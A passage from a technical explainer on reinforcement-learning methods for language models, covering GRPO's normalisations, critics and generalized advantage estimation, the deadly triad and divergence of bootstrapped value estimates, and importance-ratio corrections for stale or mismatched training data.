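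The bound limits how much a model can learn from one attempt, but it doesn't show how much the model does learn or how useful that information is. Ord acknowledges this, noting that much of the text used in pre-training is of little value. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative blog post, argues that most of what pre-training teaches is irrelevant to any given task, whereas the single bit from the reward concerns exactly what the developer wants. The post observes that reinforcement learning can bring strong gains in as few as ten updates, which would be almost impossible in pre-training.

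The limit also comes from the single final reward, not from reinforcement learning itself. In a reply recorded in the blog post *sft v rl* (2025), the researcher Susan Zhang says that the information per attempt can grow with the attempt's length if intermediate steps or tokens are rewarded. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) start from the same bound and train on written critiques, which can show where an attempt went wrong.

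### What GRPO's normalisations change

Subtracting the group mean doesn't change the direction of the average update, but GRPO also performs two divisions that can. It divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation and, in its original form, divides each response's total contribution by the response's length. Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), a 2025 variant, removes both divisions.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) illustrates the effect of the standard deviation with a group that splits 7–1. The standard deviation is 0.33, so dividing by it triples the advantages, whereas in an even group it only doubles them. The guide concludes that GRPO responds most strongly to prompts that are almost decided. That is true of the individual advantages but not of the update as a whole. Bay and Yearick prove that, with rewards of 1 and 0, the whole update from one prompt is

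σ × (average gradient of correct responses − average gradient of wrong responses)

where σ is the group's standard deviation and the gradients are those of the log-probability. Without the division, the factor is σ². An even group has σ = 0.5, so it still produces the larger update if the gradient difference is the same. The division raises the 7–1 group's update from 44% of the even group's to 66%.

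In the limit of large groups, GRPO maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p over prompts, where p is the success rate on a prompt, while Dr. GRPO maximises the average of p. Under GRPO, a small gain in success rate on a prompt with p = 0.05 therefore counts 2.3 times as much as the same gain at p = 0.5. This biases training away from maximising the average reward, though a developer might want that bias. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick with 6,000 prompts, each represented by a single adjustable number, GRPO brought the hardest quarter of the prompts to a success rate of 0.99, compared with 0.88 for Dr. GRPO.

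Dividing by length gives each token of a long response less weight in the update. With an advantage of −1, each token of a wrong answer gets −0.001 if the answer has 1,000 tokens and −0.0001 if it has 10,000. A model can therefore reduce the penalty per token by making its wrong answers longer. He and colleagues add that GRPO's updates shrink over training as responses grow longer.

Removing the division makes the updates noisier relative to their signal, because long responses are the noisiest. For a pair of responses with 1,000 and 10,000 tokens, He and colleagues' formulas give Dr. GRPO about 1.7 times as much noise relative to its signal as GRPO. Their method keeps GRPO's relative weights but rescales them to a fixed total, so that the updates stop shrinking. They describe it as unbiased, but they derive this by assuming that a response's length is unrelated to the direction of its gradient.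 If wrong answers tend to be longer than right ones, that assumption fails and some bias remains.

These choices may matter little in small experiments. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on school-level maths for 80 updates. The model reached 52.6% accuracy with standard GRPO, and 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs with Dr. GRPO. Dr. GRPO therefore led by 0.3 and 1.8 points, but its own two runs differed by 1.5 points.

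### Why pretrained models tolerate the noise

In 2024, Ahmadian and colleagues argued that developers were using PPO to control noisy updates, a problem that language models mostly don't have. They reasoned that a model that has been through pre-training and supervised fine-tuning is already a strong policy, so its updates are much less noisy than those of an agent trained from scratch. Their paper revived REINFORCE-style training and brought RLOO to language models.

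A formula from Li, Xu and colleagues helps explain this. They measure a token's noise by the squared length of its gradient with respect to the network's output scores. Averaged over the tokens that the policy might choose, this equals 1 minus the sum of the squared token probabilities. The average is almost exactly 1 for a model that picks uniformly at random among 50,000 tokens, and about 0.02 for a model that gives one token a probability of 99% and another 1%. A pretrained model is nearly sure about many of the tokens it generates, and these add little noise however long the response is. Pre-training also raises the success rate, so fewer groups fail completely.

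Results since then have largely supported this case. Kazemnejad and colleagues noted in 2025 that methods without a critic often performed well, although classical theory treats accurate credit as essential. Lambert recounts that DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying GRPO directly to a pretrained model, and used it to seed R1's reasoning. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* argues more generally that more computation can average away noise but can't remove bias, so the best methods at large scale are unbiased, even if noisy. Z.ai's return to PPO for long agent tasks is evidence against applying this rule everywhere.

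*From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) argues that one baseline per prompt is a fair approximation for a single response but a poor one after many rounds of tool use, when attempts at the same task have reached very different situations. Suppose an agent starts with a success probability of 0.5 and reaches a point where it is 0.9. From there, the average squared difference between the final reward and the baseline is 0.25 if the baseline stays at 0.5, but would be 0.09 if the baseline were the true value of 0.9. Rare actions make the noise worse because their gradients are especially large. In Zhang's example of uniform credit, an agent makes one wrong tool call in its third turn, and dozens of correct actions afterwards receive the same penalty.

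Learning from a single reward at the end is most limited when the success rate is close to zero. Fu and colleagues trained models on extremely hard maths problems and made no progress with outcome rewards alone. The models improved when each segment earned a reward for reaching intermediate results from a reference solution.

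## Estimating value from later estimates

A baseline more precise than one average per prompt needs a value for every point in the text. The value of the text up to any point depends only on the values of the texts one token longer.

### Working backwards through a small tree

In the three-step maths example, suppose the model always restates the problem first. It then finds the substitution half of the time and tries another method the other half. After the substitution, it reaches the right answer 90% of the time, and after another method, 10% of the time. Treating each step as one action, one can calculate every value by starting at the end:

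- After the substitution: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9
- After another method: 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1
- After the restatement: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5
- At the start: 1 × 0.5 = 0.5

Each line applies the Bellman equation. For text, without discounting, it is

V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) [ r(s, a) + V(s′) ]

where s′ is the text s with the action a appended, and the value after the end of the response is zero. Dynamic programming solves for values by applying this equation repeatedly. A single application to one state is a Bellman backup.

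The order of the backups affects how many sweeps are needed. If the table starts at zero and each sweep updates every entry from the previous table, the first sweep corrects the two values after the second step, the second corrects the value after the restatement, and the third corrects the value at the start. Working from the end to the beginning takes only one sweep.

The equation averages over the choices of the current policy. Murphy also gives a version that takes the best action at each state, which yields the value of the best possible policy. That version would help little with assigning credit in text, because the best possible policy would complete almost any partial solution correctly, so almost all of them would have a value of 1. PPO's critic therefore estimates the value of the current policy.

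### Replacing the table with a network

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ texts of 20 tokens. No table could hold a value for each, so PPO estimates the values with a network. Approximate dynamic programming means solving for values by repeated backups with a fitted value function, such as this network.

A table stores each value separately, but a network computes all of them from the same weights, so raising its prediction for one text also changes its predictions for similar texts. This lets the critic estimate values for texts it has never seen, but correcting one estimate can make another less accurate.

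The backups become approximate too, because the Bellman equation averages over every possible next token, but the training algorithm uses only the tokens that the policy sampled. Training also changes the policy, so the values that the critic should predict keep changing.

### Two training targets

The algorithm trains a critic by moving each prediction towards a target. V̂(s) is the critic's prediction of the true value V(s).

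The Monte Carlo target is the actual return, which here is the final reward R for every prefix of the response. The one-step target is the next reward plus the critic's prediction for the next state. Using a later prediction in this way is bootstrapping. The difference between the one-step target and the current prediction is the temporal-difference (TD) error:

δₜ = rₜ + γV̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ)

With γ = 1 and a single final reward, this is the change in the critic's prediction after each token, except at the last token, where it is R minus the last prediction. With a table, the update is

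V̂(sₜ) ← V̂(sₜ) + ηδₜ

where η is a small learning rate.

Suppose the critic starts at 0.5 everywhere, the learning rate is 0.1, and the model writes a correct solution. With Monte Carlo targets, the predictions at the start, after the restatement and after the substitution all rise to 0.55. With one-step targets, only the prediction after the substitution rises, because the other two already equal their targets. If the model writes the same solution again, the prediction after the restatement rises by 0.005. The prediction at the start doesn't move until the third time.

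One-step targets introduce this delay, but they can be much less noisy than Monte Carlo targets. After the restatement, the Monte Carlo target is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its variance is 0.25. If the later predictions are exact, the one-step target is 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability, which gives the same average of 0.5 but a variance of 0.16. At the start, the one-step target is always 0.5, so its variance is zero.

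*Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) makes the same comparison for a model that predicts whether a robot will complete its task. Ideal one-step targets and Monte Carlo targets have the same average, but the one-step targets have lower variance in the middle of an attempt. On simulated robot tasks, models trained with either target separated successes from failures about equally well, but those trained with one-step targets made more informative predictions partway through an attempt.

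This comparison assumes that the later predictions are already right. If the critic has to learn them from the same attempts, the advantage can vanish. Suppose eight attempts begin with the restatement. Four then use the substitution, and three of those succeed. The other four use another method, and one of those succeeds. Repeated one-step backups in a table give 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.5 for the value after the restatement. Counting successes gives the same value, 4/8.

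The two methods agree here because texts with different beginnings never become the same text. In a board game, by contrast, different sequences of moves can lead to the same position, so what a program learns about that position in one game helps it evaluate positions in other games. With texts, bootstrapping can still pool information across solutions if the critic makes similar predictions for similar texts, such as two solutions that reach the same equation in different words. Its benefit for language models therefore depends on how well the critic generalises.

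### Generalized advantage estimation

The TD error can also serve as an estimate of a token's advantage, since with exact values its average is the true advantage. Another is the final reward minus the current prediction, R − V̂(sₜ). Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, combined these and everything between them in one formula, which they used to teach simulated robots to walk. With γ = 1, it is

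Âₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer chooses. At λ = 0, the estimate is the TD error alone. At λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving R − V̂(sₜ).

For text with one final reward, the same formula can be written as a weighted average of later predictions and the reward, minus the current prediction:

Âₜ = (1 − λ) [ V̂(sₜ₊₁) + λV̂(sₜ₊₂) + … + λᴰ⁻²V̂(sₜ₊D₋₁) ] + λᴰ⁻¹R − V̂(sₜ)

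Here D is the number of actions from the current one through the last. The weights on the later predictions and the reward add up to 1. For the restatement in the running example, D is 3. At λ = 0.95, the weights are 0.05 on the prediction after the restatement, 0.0475 on the prediction after the substitution, and 0.9025 on the reward.

The next table gives the advantage estimates for the correct solution, first with exact values and then with a critic that predicts 0.5 everywhere.

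| Critic | Step | λ = 0 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Restatement | 0 | 0.47 | 0.5 |
| Exact | Substitution | 0.4 | 0.495 | 0.5 |
| Exact | Arithmetic | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Always 0.5 | Restatement | 0 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| Always 0.5 | Substitution | 0 | 0.475 | 0.5 |
| Always 0.5 | Arithmetic | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With exact values and λ = 0, each step gets its true advantage. With λ = 0.95, the TD errors are the same, but the restatement also gets credit for the steps after it: 0 + 0.95 × 0.4 + 0.95² × 0.1, or about 0.47. This extra credit is noise, and it averages out over many solutions at any λ if the critic is exact.

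At λ = 1, the exact critic gives the restatement and the substitution a credit of 0.5 each. The critic still affects the relative credit of the steps. *TPPO* (2026) points out that, at λ = 1, the credits of two neighbouring tokens in a response differ by exactly the change in the critic's prediction between them. The substitution raised the prediction by 0.4, so its credit is 0.4 higher than the arithmetic's.

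When λ = 0, the critic that always predicts 0.5 gives all the credit to the last step. The decisive substitution gets nothing, whether or not the solution succeeds, so the policy doesn't learn to use it more often. This is worse than GRPO's uniform credit, and any critic that makes the same prediction everywhere has the same problem. When λ = 1, every step gets 0.5, the same as with a group baseline of 0.5, so such a critic adds nothing to GRPO.

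### Bias and variance

A critic can also reward a useless step consistently. Suppose the model sometimes restates the problem, and its success probability is 0.5 whether or not it does. The critic correctly predicts 0.5 at the start but predicts 0.8 after a restatement. With λ = 0, restating the problem gets an advantage of +0.3 every time, even when the solution fails. Averaging over more responses can't remove this bias, because every response that restates the problem has the same error.

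With λ = 1, the restatement gets R − 0.5, which averages to zero. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) note in *Le Critique* that a poor critic leaves the average update correct at λ = 1 but can make individual updates noisier. The average stays correct by the rule for baselines, since V̂(sₜ) depends only on text that came before the token.

Values of λ between 0 and 1 trade one problem for the other. In the example, an error of 0.3 in a single prediction produces a bias of only 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015 at λ = 0.95. But a critic's errors tend to persist across tokens. If the critic overestimates the value by 0.3 at each of the next hundred tokens, those predictions have a combined weight of 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.994, and the bias is almost 0.3. At this λ, the advantage of a token in the middle of a long response depends almost entirely on the critic's predictions for the next few dozen tokens.

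Schulman and colleagues consider bias more harmful than variance because it can lead training to a poor solution that isn't even a local optimum, no matter how many samples are used. They also note that a discount factor below 1 biases the update even with a perfect critic, because it reduces the weight of later rewards, whereas λ below 1 causes bias only when the critic is wrong.

Wei and colleagues express the trade-off in terms of the batch size B:

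expected squared error of the update = squared bias + variance / B

Suppose a bootstrapped estimate has a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 1, while an unbiased one has a variance of 5. Averaged over a batch of 100, their mean squared errors are 0.02 and 0.05, so the biased estimate is better. The errors are equal at a batch size of 400. At 10,000, the biased estimate has an error of about 0.01 and the unbiased one 0.0005.

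### How quickly the final reward fades

In generalized advantage estimation, the final reward's direct weight shrinks by a factor of λ for every token between it and the token that receives the credit. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, trace the common default of λ = 0.95 to simulated robots and Atari video games. Rewards in those environments accumulate along the way, so their sum is noisy and an early action doesn't have to wait until the end for feedback. A language model usually has only the final reward, and its weight falls as follows:

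| λ | 100 tokens before the reward | 1,000 tokens before | 10,000 tokens before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.006 | 5 × 10⁻²³ | effectively 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.00004 | effectively 0 |
| 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00005 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

One approach is to set λ according to the length of the response. Wei and colleagues use a rule from earlier work, λ = 1 − 1/(αH), where H is the response length in tokens and α is a constant. For long responses, the weight of the final reward at the first token is then about e^(−1/α), regardless of length. This weight is 0.14 when α = 0.5 and 0.00005 when α = 0.1. With α = 0.5, a 10,000-token response gets λ = 0.9998.

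In their experiments, this choice changed how PPO compared with GRPO. On maths problems, GRPO eventually overtook PPO with α = 0.1 but only matched it with α = 0.5 or 1.5. The critic was also more useful in longer tasks. They tested this in a simulated running task where the reward came only at the end. When an attempt lasted 5 actions, GRPO led from a batch size of 16. With 200 actions, PPO with α = 0.5 or 1.5 was still ahead at the largest batch size, 65,536, but PPO with α = 0.1 had lost its lead by a batch size of 256.

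An early token can get the right credit even when the final reward has a tiny direct weight, because the critic's later predictions can carry information about that reward. Suppose the substitution comes 800 tokens before the end. An exact critic raises its prediction by 0.4 at that point, and this TD error counts in full for the tokens that produced it, even if λ is 0. When the critic is exact, the average update is correct at any λ, because the final reward has already been used to train the critic.

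But the critic has to learn those predictions first. If its targets also use λ = 0.95, each target draws on predictions an average of about 20 tokens ahead. Suppose the values for a 1,000-token response are stored in a table, and each sweep replaces every value with its target, computed from the previous sweep's values. After one sweep, the final reward has almost no influence on the value at the beginning. The reward makes up half of that value after about 50 sweeps. With one-step targets, it has no influence on that value until the 1,000th sweep. A network may learn faster than a table, because what it learns about one text can improve its predictions for others. But it also moves only part of the way to each target, and the policy changes while it is learning.

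A small λ therefore doesn't make distant credit impossible. It makes learning slower and more dependent on the critic.

### A target that moves with the critic

For a network with weights w, the one-step update becomes

w ← w + ηδₜ∇V̂(sₜ)

where ∇V̂(sₜ) is the direction in weight space that raises the prediction for sₜ fastest. The update resembles gradient descent on the squared TD error, but it leaves out a term. The target contains V̂(sₜ₊₁), which depends on the same weights, and a true gradient would include the effect of changing it. The update treats the target as a fixed number. It is therefore a semi-gradient.

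Including the term can lead to the wrong values. In the small tree, gradient descent on the average squared TD error, with both terms included, settles on values of 0.7 after the substitution and 0.3 after another method, while the true values are 0.9 and 0.1. The full gradient reduces the TD errors at the second step partly by moving the later predictions towards the earlier one, although the later ones are closer to the evidence. The semi-gradient only moves earlier predictions towards later ones, and it can reach the correct values when they are stored in a table.

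The semi-gradient loses this guarantee when a network makes the predictions. Suppose the predictions before and after the substitution are 0.5 and 0.9, and an update raises the first by 0.04. Because the two texts are nearly identical, the same change in weights might raise the second by 0.03, so the gap shrinks by only 0.01. If the second prediction rises by more than the first, the gap grows, and repeated updates can make the predictions diverge. Murphy notes that the TD update isn't the gradient of any objective function, so there may be no fixed loss that falls during training.

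In practice, PPO computes the targets for a batch and holds them constant while it updates the critic, so the critic is doing ordinary regression within that batch. PPO then uses the updated critic to compute the next batch's targets.

A low training error can therefore be misleading. If a critic predicts 0.5 at every point in a 1,000-token response, 999 of its predictions match their one-step targets, and its mean squared error is 0.00025. But its mean squared error against the final reward is 0.25, and it hasn't learned to distinguish good partial solutions from bad ones.

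*Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) found a similar effect when training a language model on maths. It measured explained variance, which is 1 minus the variance of the critic's errors divided by the variance of its targets. A value near 1 normally indicates a good fit. With targets computed at λ = 0.99, explained variance quickly approached 1, but the policy's training remained unstable. Training the critic on the final reward instead made the policy's training steadier.

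The final reward doesn't depend on the critic's weights, so using it as the target makes training the critic an ordinary regression problem. Yuan and colleagues argue that the extra noise is tolerable for language models, because a single score at the end varies less than a sum of many rewards. They propose separate settings, such as λ = 1 for the critic's targets and λ = 0.95 for the policy's advantages. Wei and colleagues also train the critic at λ = 1 and use a smaller λ for the policy, as does *Best Practice Critic Optimization*. Venkatraman and colleagues use λ = 1 for both.

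When a critic is trained with λ = 1, none of its targets contain its own predictions, so it isn't doing approximate dynamic programming. The policy's update still bootstraps if its own λ is below 1. Yuan and colleagues claim that any value function can be used in this update without adding bias, but their derivation removes only the current prediction, V̂(sₜ), which acts as a baseline. The later predictions remain in the estimate, and their errors can bias the policy.

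## When bootstrapped estimates diverge

Training a value network on its own later predictions can do more than bias the estimates: it can make them grow without limit. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* traces this to a combination of three ingredients, which it calls the deadly triad:

- Function approximation: one set of weights produces the predictions for many states, so changing one prediction changes others.
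- Bootstrapping: the training target for one state contains the prediction for a later state.
- Off-policy learning: the training data come from different behaviour than that of the policy whose values the algorithm is estimating, so some states appear too often and others too rarely.

### One weight and two states

Suppose every attempt passes through state A, then state B, and then ends. The reward is always zero, so both states have a true value of zero. The value function has a single weight w and predicts w for A and 2w for B, so it is correct when w = 0. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) uses a similar example, taken from a 1997 paper by John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy.

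The one-step update multiplies the TD error by the gradient of the prediction. Without discounting, it gives:

| Transition | TD error | Gradient | Change in w per unit step size |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 2w − w = w | 1 | +w |
| B to the end | 0 − 2w = −2w | 2 | −4w |

If the algorithm trains only on the transition from A to B, w moves away from zero. With w = 1 and a step size of 0.1, it becomes 1.1, then 1.21, and passes 100 after 49 updates. Each update raises A's prediction toward B's, but it raises B's by twice as much.

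If we also update on the transition from B to the end, the net change is w − 4w = −3w. With the same step size, each pair of updates multiplies w by 0.7, so after ten pairs w is below 0.03.

Whether w grows depends on how often the algorithm trains on B relative to A, because B's prediction is A's target. If it trains on A k times for each time it trains on B, the net change in w is (k − 4)w, so w grows when k exceeds 4. Training on complete attempts by the policy keeps the updates balanced, because every attempt that visits A also visits B.

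Updates need to match how often the policy visits each state, so training on A and B equally often doesn't always keep w stable. Suppose B leads back to itself 90% of the time, so that an attempt visits it ten times on average. The average TD error at B is then 0.9 × 2w − 2w = −0.2w, and an update there changes w by −0.4w. Training on A and B equally often gives a net change of +0.6w, and w diverges. Training on B ten times as often as A, as the policy's own attempts would, gives w − 4w = −3w again.

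In this example, removing any one ingredient prevents the divergence. If a table stores the two values separately, training on A alone moves A's value to B's, which may be wrong but is finite. If the target is the actual return, which is zero, training on A alone changes w by −w, and w converges. Partial bootstrapping, as in generalized advantage estimation, uses targets that mix B's prediction and the final reward. Training on A alone then changes w by (1 − 2λ)w, so w grows only if λ is below 0.5.

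### What theory guarantees

The Bellman backup alone does not make estimates diverge. When values are stored in a table and the discount factor γ is below 1, backing up every state shrinks the largest error to at most γ times its previous size. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves this for a variant that uses a smooth approximation to the value of the best action.

The divergence comes from fitting a function to the backed-up values. In the version of the example without the loop, one backup turns the predictions w and 2w into the targets 2w and 0. Fitting only A's target doubles the weight, while fitting both targets by least squares reduces it to 0.4w.

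Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved in 1997 that TD(λ) converges for any λ from 0 to 1 when the value function is linear, meaning a weighted sum of fixed features of the state. The proof also assumes that the discount factor is below 1, the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, and the states come from running the policy being evaluated.

Estimates that converge can still be inaccurate. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's bound guarantees only that the final error is at most (1 − λγ)/(1 − γ) times the smallest error that any weights could achieve. With γ = 0.99, this factor is 100 at λ = 0, about 6 at λ = 0.95, and 1 at λ = 1.

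Leemon Baird's 1995 counterexample shows that bootstrapped estimates can diverge when states are not updated in proportion to how often the policy visits them. The version in Sutton and Barto's textbook has seven states, eight weights and a reward of zero, and the weights can represent the true values exactly. The policy under evaluation always moves to the seventh state and stays there, but the algorithm updates all seven states equally often. From a typical starting point, updates at the other six states keep raising a weight they share with the seventh, and updates at the seventh lower it too little to compensate. The weights grow without limit, even if the algorithm uses exact averages instead of random samples.

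These results are for linear functions, whereas a language model's critic is a deep network. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy also constructed a nonlinear value function that diverges even when the states come from the policy itself. Theory therefore doesn't guarantee that a neural critic will converge, but it doesn't show that divergence is likely either.

### How often deep networks diverge

Deep Q-networks learned to play many Atari games despite combining function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy training. A deep Q-network predicts the value of each action. Its training target is the reward plus the discounted estimated value of the best next action, and it trains on stored transitions from earlier play.

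Van Hasselt and colleagues tested when this combination fails. They trained variants of the deep Q-network on 57 games with 336 combinations of settings and three runs of each, more than 57,000 runs in total. They limited each reward to between −1 and 1 and set γ to 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100. They called any estimate beyond this limit "soft divergence".

No run produced infinite values. But soft divergence occurred in 61% of the runs with plain Q-learning. Estimates often rose above a million and then fell back below 100. Its frequency depended on each part of the triad:

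| Change in plain Q-learning | Runs with soft divergence |
|---|---|
| Looking ten steps ahead instead of one | Fell from 94% to 21% |
| Using a larger network instead of a small one | Rose from 53% to 67% |
| Replaying transitions with large errors more often | Rose from 52% to 77% |

Van Hasselt and colleagues had expected larger networks to behave more like lookup tables. To their surprise, larger networks showed soft divergence more often, though they also played better.

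A common safeguard is a target network, a separate copy of the value network that supplies the targets and is updated only occasionally. The most stable methods in the experiment used one. Double Q-learning, which also corrects a tendency to overestimate, had a soft-divergence rate of about 10%. In the linear two-state example, a target network only slows the divergence.

Unrealistic values generally went with poor play. There were exceptions, in which the estimates reached about 1,000 but still ranked the actions roughly correctly.

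### Small errors over a long chain

A value function can also settle on finite but badly wrong values. Suppose a critic trained on one-step targets ends up predicting 0.0005 more than its target at every token. Each prediction then includes the next one's error plus another 0.0005, so over a 1,000-token response the first prediction is 0.5 too high, although the TD error at each token is only 0.0005 in size. If each target used the value 64 tokens ahead, there would be about 16 backups, and the same error per backup would add up to 0.008.

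*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect in a simulated combination lock. The lock has H states in a line and two actions. The correct action moves the agent one state forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. The agent receives a reward of -1 for every step until it reaches the end.

They compared deep Q-networks with one-step and 64-step targets on locks from 256 to 4,096 states long. The training data covered each lock evenly, so missing data couldn't explain a failure. In the longest lock, information about the goal needs 4,096 one-step backups to reach the start, but only 64 backups of 64 steps each.

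As the lock grew, performance fell faster with one-step targets. The two networks had similar TD errors, but the one-step network's predictions were much further from the true values. Its errors also grew with distance from the goal. Larger networks and lower learning rates helped little or not at all.

Park and colleagues also tested four standard methods on four hard simulated robot tasks, using fixed datasets of up to a billion transitions, about 1,000 times the usual size. No method solved all four tasks, and all failed completely on the hardest, which involved moving eight cubes. Enlarging one method's networks up to 35-fold, to 591 million parameters, didn't solve the problem. Targets computed over several steps improved results on many of the tasks.

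Accumulated value errors can't explain all these failures, because one of the four methods imitates the data and has no value function. Park and colleagues argue that long tasks also make the policy harder to learn. Imitation improved on some tasks when one network chose intermediate goals and another chose the actions to reach them. Only one method, which combined this division with longer-range value targets, made real progress on all four tasks, and it didn't master them all.

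In a blog post on these results, *Q-learning is not yet scalable*, Park doubts that current Q-learning can handle tasks with more than about 100 meaningful decisions. Looking further ahead reduces the number of backups only by a constant factor, so the problem returns on long enough tasks. Park expects policy-gradient methods to have this problem much less, because they can use generalized advantage estimation instead of strict one-step targets.

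### Which language-model methods bootstrap

Every value function for text is an approximation, so the remaining questions are which methods bootstrap and which use off-policy data.

A critic trained with λ = 1 doesn't bootstrap, so the classical deadly triad doesn't apply to it, even when its training responses come from an older policy. It can still be inaccurate, for example because it learns the older policy's chances of success rather than the current policy's.

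A critic trained with λ below 1 bootstraps, and errors can accumulate along its chain of targets. With λ = 0.95, each target reaches about 20 tokens ahead on average, so a 10,000-token response spans about 500 backups. With λ = 0.9998, it spans about two.

PPO usually trains its critic on complete responses from a recent version of the policy. Each prefix of a response appears once, so prefixes occur in the training data about as often as the policy would produce them. This makes the kind of divergence in the two-state example less likely. A system could overrepresent early prefixes if it trained repeatedly on the beginnings of long agent tasks before their endings were available.

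Q-learning for language models comes much closer to the full triad. ILQL (implicit language Q-learning), which Charlie Snell and colleagues introduced in 2022, learns the values of tokens from a fixed collection of text, such as old dialogues. It is designed to estimate the values of a better policy than the one that produced the text, which makes it off-policy. During generation, it raises an ordinary language model's probabilities for tokens with high estimated advantages.

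Another problem is that the highest of many noisy value estimates tends to be too high. Suppose all 50,000 tokens in a vocabulary have the same true value, but their estimates contain independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest estimate will be about 0.4 too high on average, and bootstrapping passes this error to earlier states. ILQL reduces this risk by learning from the better outcomes among tokens that occur in the data, instead of taking a maximum over the whole vocabulary. It also uses a target network.

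ArCHer, which Yifei Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2024 for agents that act over several turns, shortens the chain of backups by bootstrapping from one turn to the next instead of one token to the next. Its critic evaluates whole messages and learns from a store of past interactions, while a separate policy-gradient step trains the model to choose individual tokens. In a task with 20 turns of 500 tokens each, the critic's chain has about 20 backups instead of 10,000.

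*Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025) replaces the numerical value with a written evaluation. After an action, a language model reads the result and describes one way the task might continue, up to success or failure. It then judges the action from the observed result and this prediction, and the judgement becomes the training target. A written evaluation can't grow to infinity as a number can, but a mistaken prediction can still enter the evaluation of an earlier action.

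Another difficulty is initializing the Q-values. A pretrained language model outputs logits, scores that it converts into token probabilities. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), which studies path-finding problems, trains the logits to serve directly as Q-values. But the logits don't start out as estimates of reward. Adding 10 to all of them doesn't change the token probabilities, but it would raise the predicted reward by 10 if they were Q-values.

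*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) derives a conversion for training that penalises the policy π for moving away from a reference policy π_b. Rearranged, it is

Q(s, a) = V(s) + τ log( π(a | s) / π_b(a | s) )

where τ sets the strength of the penalty. If training starts at the reference policy, the logarithm is zero and every token has the same Q-value, V(s). The method can therefore begin with the skills of an existing language model.

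Some process reward models also bootstrap. *TDRM* (2025) trains its reward model with temporal differences, so the score after one reasoning step helps set the target for the score before it. Training on old solutions doesn't automatically create the imbalance in the two-state example. If one earlier policy generated all the solutions and the reward model trains on them in full, each step appears as often as that policy produced it. The scores may, however, be out of date for the current policy.

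### Stale text and mismatched engines

PPO and GRPO count as on-policy methods, but they rarely train on text from exactly the current policy. Developers often split a large batch of responses into several updates, so the later updates use text from older weights. Asynchronous systems keep generating text during training, so several versions of the model may write parts of the same response. Marek and Ryabinin (2026) point out in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* that some coding tasks finish in minutes while others take hours or days, so text from the longer tasks can be especially stale.

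The same weights can also give different probabilities. Most systems use a fast inference engine to generate text and a separate training engine to compute gradients. The two may use different numerical precision or add numbers in a different order, which can change the result because of rounding. Marek and Ryabinin note that in one four-bit number format, (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 equals 3, but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) equals 2.

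The mismatch is usually larger in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many subnetworks. A tiny rounding difference can send a token through a different subnetwork and change the output substantially. One remedy, routing replay, records which subnetworks the model used during generation and reuses them during training.

### Importance ratios

The standard correction for off-policy data is the importance ratio. If q is the probability of a token under the policy that generated it, and p is its probability under the policy in training, then

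ρ = p / q

Multiplying each sample by its ratio corrects the average. Tokens that the sampler chose too often count for less, and tokens that it chose too rarely count for more. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, separate the two sources of error by writing the ratio as a product:

ρ = (old policy in the training engine / old policy in the inference engine) × (current policy / old policy)

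The first factor measures the mismatch between the engines. The second, with both probabilities from the training engine, measures staleness.

An exact correction for a whole response multiplies the ratios of all its tokens, and this product becomes extremely variable as the response gets longer. Suppose each token is an independent choice between two words. The sampler gives each word a probability of 0.5, and the policy in training gives them 0.51 and 0.49. Each ratio is then 1.02 or 0.98. The product averages exactly 1 at any length, but its variance grows as follows:

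| Tokens | Variance of the product |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 54 |
| 100,000 | 2 × 10¹⁷ |

At 100,000 tokens, a typical response has a weight of about 2 × 10⁻⁹. The average weight is still 1 because a few extremely rare responses have enormous weights. No realistic batch would contain enough of these responses for the correction to be useful, even though it is unbiased in theory.

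*Failure Makes the Agent Stronger* (2025) gives the worst case. If each ratio's logarithm lies between −L and L, the product for T tokens lies between e^(−LT) and e^(LT). With L = 0.01 and 1,000 tokens, the product can range from 0.00005 to 22,000. The geometric mean of the ratios, which is the product raised to the power 1/T, stays between 0.99 and 1.01. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (GSPO, 2025) uses this mean and applies PPO-style clipping to whole responses. The mean is much more stable than the product, but the update is no longer exactly right on average.

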